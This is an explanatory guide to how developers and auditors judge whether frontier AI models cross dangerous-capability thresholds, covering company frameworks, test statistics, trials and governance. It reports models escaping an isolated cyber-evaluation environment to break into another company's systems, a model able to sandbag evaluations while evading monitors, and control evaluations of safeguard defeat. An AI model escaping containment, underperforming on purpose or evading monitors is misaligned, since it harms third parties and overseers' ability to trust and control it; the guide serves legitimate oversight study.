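# How to Determine Whether an AI System Has Crossed a Dangerous-Capability Threshold

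## What a capability threshold is and who declares it crossed

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model could contribute to severe harm and its developer must put stronger safeguards in place. Examples of such harm include someone building a biological weapon with a model's advice, or a model on its own planning and carrying out an attack on well-defended computer systems. Thresholds apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

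The first company policy built on this idea appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve that had done so by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Law has begun to rely on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define thresholds and assess models against them, and signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining risk tiers that are "measurable". Neither text settles whether a particular model has reached a given level, so someone still has to determine that.

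### The if-then logic

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, gave them their usual wording in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them.

In his example, the "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model). A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

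Part of the appeal is political. People who expect such a model next year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never be built, because the second group expects the commitment to require little beyond testing.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed that a threshold capability should be one that could plausibly lead to harm in a way that can be described, might emerge fairly soon, and would require safeguards difficult enough to need advance planning. The capability should also create a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Large-scale fraud may not meet that test, because banks would probably respond to the first incidents before the losses mounted. Karnofsky noted that companies had published their own thresholds with little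 explanation of how they chose them, and he expected any method to require judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance.

### The thresholds in force in late 2026

The three leading frameworks have all recently been revised or are being rewritten. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, but the company announced in August that it was rewriting it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still using the framework's two levels on 5 November, when it rated a new model "Critical" and compared it with a predecessor rated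 "High", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

| Framework | Level | What the level marks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High | Abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. Safeguards fall due before deployment. |
| | Critical | Abilities that bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat without ready precedent. Safeguards fall due during development. |
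| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 | CB-1 | Chemical or biological weapons of known kinds |
| | CB-2 | Novel chemical or biological weapons |
| | AI R&D | AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Tracked capability level | Significant risk, at a lower level of ability than the critical one |
| | Critical capability level | Heightened risk of severe harm if the developer adds no mitigations |

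OpenAI applies its two levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind covers similar areas and adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

The wording of such a definition leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry, as METR reproduces it, describes a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" has a stated baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. "Novice" is defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which includes both a second-year biology student and a retired laboratory technician, who could do very different things unaided. "Meaningful" is not defined. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand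 to one in a hundred, reasonable people could disagree about whether it had "enabled" anything, because the gain would be tenfold but ninety-nine novices in a hundred would still fail.

The Critical level for cybersecurity is closer to something that can be counted. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* says a model can meet it by developing working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's maker) "in multiple hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention". An exploit either works or doesn't, but someone still has to decide which systems are hardened and how many make "multiple". When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level in September, its *Path to Astra* paraphrased the test as "many well-protected systems" and added the condition that the model have the right tools and access.

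Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows that even a numerical definition can be ambiguous. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, which differ if progress also depends on scarce computing power. Version 3.1 chose the first meaning. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report of a model's test results and its safety conclusions) which found that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, because the filing concerns the direction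 of the company's research and the card concerns a single model. Whether the threshold has been crossed therefore depends on what is being measured against it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its framework used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores predate the 2026 revisions, but Google DeepMind still concedes in version 3.1 of its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

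### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, not what it tends to do (its propensity) or what safeguards its developer has put around it. If a model declines to help with a pathogen, that is no evidence that it lacks the knowledge, because the refusal is a propensity that the developer trained into it as a safeguard. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that users can often get around a model's refusals with a "jailbreak", and that anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training altogether.

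The frameworks do not fully separate the three. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice define risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. Google DeepMind can accept the risk from a model at the company's tracked level for AI research and misalignment if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean both a level of ability and its corresponding mitigations.

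In a company's announcement, "this model has not crossed the threshold" and "this model is safe to release" are separate claims supported by separate evidence. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November but released it to a small group of vetted customers, relying on restricted access and other safeguards to manage the capability.

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can miss that its model has crossed a threshold, and then release or store the model with too weak protection. It can also declare a threshold crossed when the model is still below it, and pay for unnecessary protection.

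A missed threshold mostly endangers outsiders, such as people exposed to a weapon or a hospital whose systems go down. A false alarm first harms the developer, through delayed releases, security work and lost revenue, and then the users who go without a useful tool. Karnofsky counts these losses in full. By his criterion, the expected damage that safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including delays and restrictions on beneficial uses.

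It matters who weighs the costs and benefits of safeguards, because a developer that bears only part of the harm needs a higher probability of danger to justify them on its own account. If *C* is the cost of the safeguards, *D* is the expected harm they avert if the model is over the threshold, and *p* is the probability that it is, the safeguards are worth having when *pD* exceeds *C*, or *p* > *C/D*. In an invented example, safeguards cost $100 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point if the model is over the threshold. *D* is then $1 billion, so society should want the safeguards once that probability exceeds 10%. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the damage would put *D* at $100 million, so it would not gain from the safeguards even if it were certain the model was over the threshold.

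The same reasoning supports acting before the evidence is complete. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are required once tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels for a similar reason, and OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, when it could not rule out the Critical level. These measures lead to more false alarms but fewer misses. However, the buffer can shrink. If Google DeepMind judges that a model that set off an alert is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, its response may include updating the alert threshold. That is sensible when the alert was crude, but it leaves the company in control of both the alert and the threshold that triggers it.

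In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that confident rule-outs were becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". A rule-out is a finding that a model is below a threshold, based on its failure at tasks that a model above the threshold would pass. Anthropic didn't rely on that finding alone. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have if the model had crossed the threshold.

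### Who makes the call

In each of these cases, the company that built the model decided. OpenAI bases its thresholds on accounts of how harm could arise, which an internal Safety Advisory Group approves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says decisions about whether a model's protections suffice "may be reviewed" with that group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed". Anthropic's written policy goes somewhat further. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a role in choosing the company's board, can request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers comment on the company's finding but do not replace it.

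Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most of the frameworks who in the company held final decision or veto rights, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers scored documents, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down.

Experts outside the companies disliked this arrangement when surveyed in September and October 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to +2. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43. Leaving the decision to governments alone scored −0.42, while respondents favoured panels that bring together governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

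Respondents' views on verification were less one-sided. Accredited third parties scored highest as judges of whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.28), followed by state actors (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79). Respondents rated each statement separately, so many probably wanted both the companies and someone else to check. The statement with the most support in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

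The sample calls for some caution because most of the 379 people invited belonged to an OECD network of policy experts, fewer than half took part, and only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector. Private-sector respondents were less inclined to agree that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.33 for everyone else. The survey also had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good tool.

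### Three routes to a finding

Most evidence today comes from internal evaluation, in which the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations on its own model. These test whether the model can do something that would matter for severe harm, whether or not it is inclined to. The developer starts with more than anyone else, including the weights, the unreleased versions, the computing power and the staff who know how to get the best out of the model. The weakness, as in the arithmetic above, is that the testers work for the company that a false alarm would hurt. Honest testers also cut corners under time pressure. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the effect on its conclusions was probably small.

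External auditors come from government institutes, nonprofits or private firms. They may test the model themselves or check the developer's evidence and reasoning. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model's abilities. The main advantage of external auditors is that they gain nothing directly from a launch. But unless a law or contract provides otherwise, the developer chooses them, decides what they see and for how long, and sometimes pays them. A few jurisdictions have started to legislate on audits.

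In whistleblowing, an employee or contractor reports that the company has hidden a test result, skipped a test or described a model as weaker than its own staff believe it to be. This does not usually produce a new measurement, but it can reveal what an auditor who receives only what the company hands over may never learn. The insider takes a personal risk and may have seen only a fragment of the evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its internal policy on reporting breaches of its framework, adding channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something counts as a violation, alongside a ban on retaliation. A company can change such a policy whenever it likes, so an insider's protection depends heavily on whether the law also prohibits retaliation for that kind of report.

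## Turning a threshold into a test with a stated error rate

Developers, auditors and insiders all have to connect the wording of a threshold to something they can observe. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry, for example, refers to "meaningful" assistance, which no test measures directly. To get a number, an evaluator has to decide who the attacker is, find out what stops that attacker today, pick a task that represents that obstacle, set a passing score, and leave some room for improvement before the next test. Statistics can put an error rate on the score, but evaluators can only estimate by judgement the risk of error in the choices behind it.

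### From a threat model to a cut-off

A threat model describes who could cause a particular harm, by what steps and with what resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the problem to climbing a ladder to reach a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harm, such as the release of a lethal pathogen, becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder consists of the actor's resources and expertise. Every actor starts with some rungs, and a model may add others by writing code, troubleshooting failures or drawing up plans.

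The same ability can therefore matter a great deal to one actor and hardly at all to another. CSIS describes a case in which researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and found 16 that worked. This took expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models and extensive laboratory screening. Such models might help a well-equipped laboratory somewhat, but a novice would still lack most of the expertise and equipment needed.

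Next, the evaluator looks for the bottleneck that stops the actor today. A model that explains uranium enrichment perfectly does not supply centrifuges or fissile material, so testing its explanations would reveal little about whether an ordinary person could build a nuclear weapon. The explanations could be more useful to a state that already has nuclear engineers and an industrial base.

Suppose a criminal group has bought a stolen login to a company's network but has nobody skilled enough to take over the rest of it. The bottleneck is skilled labour, and a reasonable way to test whether a model could supply it is to have the model take over a simulated company network by itself. This resembles a real attack, which chains dozens of steps across several machines, more closely than ordinary hacking puzzles that test one skill at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government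 body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated network called "The Last Ones". AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

The right cut-off depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. If the group loses its access the first time it trips an alarm, a model that succeeds one time in ten is not much help. If the group can try ten similar companies, the same model gives it a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The cut-off should also account for what the group could do without the model. CSIS recommends measuring the risk that a model adds to the tools an actor already has. By that measure, even a high success rate might add little if the group could hire a human intruder just as cheaply.

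### Room for improvement before the next test

A cut-off needs a margin, because a model can gain ability between tests through further training or better tools, and its successor may be much stronger. AISI's forecasts show how hard it is to set that margin. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

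Suppose a threshold corresponds to 20-hour tasks and the best current model manages 8-hour ones. The gap, a factor of 2.5 or about 1.3 doublings, would close in 10.6 months at the November rate and 6.2 months at the February rate. A developer that tested every six months would therefore test again before the gap closed at either rate, though only just at the February rate.

A sudden jump in capability could still outpace that schedule. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Epoch's scale differs from AISI's, so the figures do not convert exactly, but a jump of that size would use up the 6.2-month margin in a single release. A margin in months works when progress is steady, but to guard against jumps, a developer has to test each new model before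 anyone, including its own staff, relies on it.

### What each kind of test can show

The tests that come closest to the actual harm generally cost the most.

| Kind of test | Main cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Writing good questions; each run is cheap | Whether the model has the relevant knowledge |
| Agent task | Building a realistic environment, plus computing time | Whether the model can carry out the steps alone in that environment |
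| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' time | Abilities that no fixed test covers, though rarely a repeatable success rate |
| Trial with human participants | Recruitment, supervision and sometimes a laboratory | How much better people do with the model than without it |

Question sets are cheap enough to run on every new version of a model, but they soon become too easy. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written in early 2025, gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology questions released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. A very low score on such questions is informative, because a model that cannot spot the mistake in a written procedure is unlikely to help a novice fix a failed experiment. But a high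 score does not show whether the novice could carry out the corrected procedure.

Agent tasks suit cybersecurity because real attacks also take place on computers, so a task can closely resemble the attack it represents. In biology, a model can design an experiment in a simulated environment, but someone still has to do the physical work.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and follow up whatever looks promising. Transformer describes it as slower and more expensive than benchmarks, but still able to detect improvement after models have reached the top benchmark scores. The results depend on the specialists, so two teams may reach different conclusions about the same model.

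Trials with human participants measure uplift directly, though the tasks they test can stop short of the harm. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Because this is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the other group would have. That would be a large effect, but the participants only wrote procedures and did not produce a virus.

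### Ten attempts at one network

AISI's results on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, show how much uncertainty remains even after a careful test. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

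If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the number of successes in ten attempts follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval contains the values of *p* that the result does not make too surprising. For 3 of 10, the lower end is the value at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The calculation gives these ranges:

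| Result | Exact 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (April) | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (May) | 26% to 88% |

The two intervals overlap heavily. If both versions had the same true rate, a gap of three or more successes in either direction would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so these results alone are not enough to be confident that the model had improved. But Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

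A model that failed all ten attempts could still be dangerous. If *p* is its chance of success on each attempt, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. At the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, a result of 0 of 10 is therefore compatible with a model that takes over the network about one time in four. An attacker who made ten attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

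Excluding lower success rates takes many more attempts, all of them failures:

| True success rate to exclude (95% confidence) | Consecutive failures needed |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

AISI let some attempts on this network run to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so 299 attempts of that length would use about 30 billion. A developer could use fewer tokens by stopping hopeless attempts early, but it would then have to show that those attempts would have failed.

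Evaluators can also fix a rule before the test and calculate how often it will be wrong. Suppose they believe a dangerous model would succeed in at least half of its attempts, and they agree to treat a model as below the threshold if it succeeds in no more than two of ten. If a model's true success rate is exactly 50%, they would wrongly place it below the threshold 5.5% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, which they regard as harmless, they would raise a false alarm 7% of the time. But if a model with a 30% rate is already dangerous, they would miss it 38% of the time.

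GPT-5.5's two reported results would fall on opposite sides of that line. AISI first reported that the model had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and Help Net Security later gave the figure as 3 of 10. One extra success would have changed the verdict, although the two results are statistically almost indistinguishable. Reporting only "passed" or "did not pass" hides this, so a developer should also report the number of attempts, the rule and the interval.

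These intervals account only for chance variation between repeated attempts on one network, not for differences between that network and others. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the simulated network had no active defences, so a model that took it over might still fail against a company whose security staff were watching. More attempts on the same network would narrow the interval but would not show whether the model could succeed against a defended one.

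### What a rule-out assumes

In a rule-out, the evaluator observes only that the model failed. The claim that a dangerous model would have passed comes from the threat model and can be wrong in several ways.

The attacker may supply what the model lacks. AISI counts an attempt that stops at step 22 of 32 as a failure, which is correct if the threshold concerns a model acting alone, but a criminal group with one moderately skilled member might be able to finish the remaining steps. The attacker may also take a route the test does not include, or the testers may fail to bring out an ability the model has.

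The effect on the error rate can be large. Suppose evaluators are 80% confident that a dangerous model would succeed in at least half of its attempts, and that in the worst case, if they are wrong, the test would always clear a dangerous model. Under the two-of-ten rule, the chance of clearing a dangerous model is then 0.8 × 5.5% + 20%, or about 24%. Running a thousand attempts instead of ten would shrink only the first term, so the chance could never fall below 20%.

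If harmless models succeed one time in ten, evaluators who initially thought there was a 30% chance that the model was dangerous would lower their estimate to about 10% after the test classified it as safe. In the earlier example, society would break even on the $100 million safeguards at a 10% risk, so the result would not settle whether to install them.

Better evidence for the assumption is therefore often more useful than extra attempts. Evaluators can give the test to people known to have the dangerous skill. If most of them fail, a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Evaluators can also make the test easier than the real task. Failure on AISI's network is more reassuring because the network has no active defences, and a model that cannot take over an undefended network is unlikely to manage a defended one. The lack of defences also makes success less alarming,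 so a single test rarely works well for both ruling out a capability and confirming it.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The obvious way to avoid arguing about stand-ins in biology is to test whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026, with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). CSIS summarises the trial as finding that AI had no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

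The trial found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a large one. With only nine completions, the 95% interval for the difference (Newcombe's method) runs from roughly ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. The upper end would mean that AI doubled the share of novices who finished. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

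Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes anything from a modest handicap to a substantial benefit. Small effects on single tasks could compound. Across three independent tasks with the same multiplier, a factor of 1.4 would multiply the completion rate for the whole sequence by about 2.7, and the ends of the interval would multiply it by about 0.4 and 18.

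The trial therefore doesn't establish whether those models had crossed a threshold, partly for statistical reasons and partly because a developer has to decide how much uplift its threshold requires before any trial can test for it. The trial would be fairly strong evidence that the models fell short if "meaningful" assistance meant a fivefold improvement on a typical task, but it would be inconclusive if that meant a 50% improvement.

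The trial's results also came late. The models were more than half a year old by then, and developers had already released stronger ones. A trial this slow may give the most direct answer, but about a model that few people still use. It is still useful for checking the cheaper tests. If models scored near expert level on written biology questions, but novices who used them did no better in the lab than novices without them, the questions were a poor measure of what limits novices.

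### When models pass every test

Passing a stand-in task does not prove that a model is above the threshold, because the task covers only one step and the actor may still lack another. Once a model passes all the available tests, evaluators can no longer rule out danger, but they may not be able to demonstrate it either. AISI has largely reached this point in cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored too close to the maximum in AISI's test environment for it to measure further gains.

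Evaluators can build harder tests, such as networks with active defences, but these take time to build and may not stay difficult for long. They can also look at what models do outside the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and moved from system to system. Evaluators can't calculate a success rate from an incident like this, because nobody knows how many comparable opportunities did not lead to an intrusion. But one real intrusion shows that the ability exists, even if many other attempts fail.

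Otherwise, the developer can treat the threshold as crossed and argue from its safeguards. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that this is a move from claiming "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to claiming that it cannot do them under very close watch. Some tests of the safeguards measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Others, which Redwood Research has developed as "control evaluations", check whether the model could defeat the safety measures if it were trying to. Human testers play the hostile model and propose strategies for it.

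Chan considered the field "not at all" ready for this in early 2025, when such tests were rudimentary and had no common standard. A control evaluation also tests the safeguards rather than the model's ability, so a successful result no longer applies if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the safeguards.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids stand-in tasks altogether. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, the evaluator records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

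log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
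| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities, not yet known | about 50% |

The last column gives the geometric mean, calculated as e^(−log-perplexity), assuming natural logarithms. Pachocki proposed that developers should not cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* endorsed perplexity "used alongside other evaluations" as the most promising basis for shared thresholds, but did not specify a value.

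Perplexity has advantages over the tests above. A developer can calculate it before turning the base model into a product, and it has stayed useful while one benchmark after another became too easy. It also captures improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called it "a natural metric to track".

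However, the values are hard to compare between companies. Pachocki acknowledged that developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average even when two models predict the same text equally well. OpenAI could publish a limit of 0.70 on its own code, but the limit would be meaningless for Anthropic or Google until the companies had a common test text and a way to correct for differences in how they divide it into tokens. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no published figures from other laboratories for comparison.

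Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's values because the code is private, according to the Greek outlet Infocom, which cites TechCrunch. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to hold rivals to the same limit. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, supporters of training-compute thresholds liked them partly because outsiders can verify them, although experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. Making the test text public would let outsiders check the values, but companies could then train on it and lower their scores without making their models more capable in general.

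Perplexity also doesn't reflect gains from reasoning. Pachocki noted that letting a model reason step by step drastically increases its capabilities without reducing its perplexity. On OpenAI's graph, as thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart, although OpenAI had greatly extended what its models could do in between. A capability threshold based on perplexity alone would miss many crossings because it would treat models like these as near equals.

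Even a perfectly comparable value would not show which dangerous abilities a model has. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which values, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so there is a minimum value that no model can go below, and nobody knows what it is. Near that minimum, he expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in ability, so the same improvement could add more risk at one point on the scale than at another.

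More modestly, a developer could use log-perplexity as an internal alarm, agreeing to repeat its expensive tests whenever a new base model's log-perplexity had fallen by a set amount since the last round. It would not need to compare its models with anyone else's, and thezvi argues that the path within a single family of models matters most at first. The developer would need a second trigger for improvements in reasoning and tools, which can make the same base model much more capable.

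## Running the developer's own evaluations and reaching a verdict

Much of the testing for dangerous capabilities still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, published in November 2026. The developer chooses which version of a model to test, who reviews the results and how much the public learns about them, so its verdict depends on these choices as well as on the scores.

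### From checkpoint to system card

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. Testing only the finished model, though simplest, comes too late for a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level, which requires safeguards during development. By then employees may also have been using the model in their own work.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, it added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In late September, the company argued that developers should also have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The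 goal, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, is a full "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation.

An evaluation process tied to product launches would skip models that are never released to the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers two internal models, one of which is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and meant only for use inside the company, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

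Evaluators prefer to test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, so they don't mistake a refusal for inability. It also resembles what a thief could make from stolen weights. A less restricted version of the product can partly substitute for it. OpenAI measured its published cyber results for Astra on the configuration for Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives defenders more advanced cyber abilities than the default product offers. If that configuration still refuses some tasks, the results understate what the underlying model can do.

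OpenAI puts the results into a report on the model's capabilities and writes a second report on its safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This leaves the decision to people who are also responsible for the company's revenue. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers compliance with laws such as the EU AI Act. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a finding under one does not automatically apply under the other.

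In August, a dispute arose over who does the underlying work at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams now handle the separate risks. Constantin worries that no single team sees all of them together.

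The last step is to read the system card. One unflattering result in the Astra card is that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors. This affects how far anyone can trust a low score. The card's change log (OpenAI, 2026) also records changes since the launch, including new versions of some alignment evaluations on 22 September and an appendix on a new product a week later, so anyone relying on a card should note its date. Readers can check the reasoning in a card more easily than the measurements, especially when the developer built the test in-house.

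### What only insiders have

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work in its laboratories. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the project, they may receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the engineers. OpenAI's own researchers work with these every day.

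If a test's questions and answers were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall rather than capability. A developer can search the data for them directly, but an outsider without the data has to guess from the model's behaviour.

Testing a series of checkpoints shows how an ability develops during training. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks warning signs of misaligned behaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify a run. The same method could show whether a model's success rate on a cyber task was still climbing when training stopped, which a single test of the final version cannot show.

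Developers can also use their own computing power to run the hundreds of long attempts needed to rule out a low success rate, though this leaves less for training or paying customers. Their time is limited, however. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. A laboratory trial with novices would not fit between releases.

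OpenAI had all this access and still misjudged the model that broke into Hugging Face in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do.

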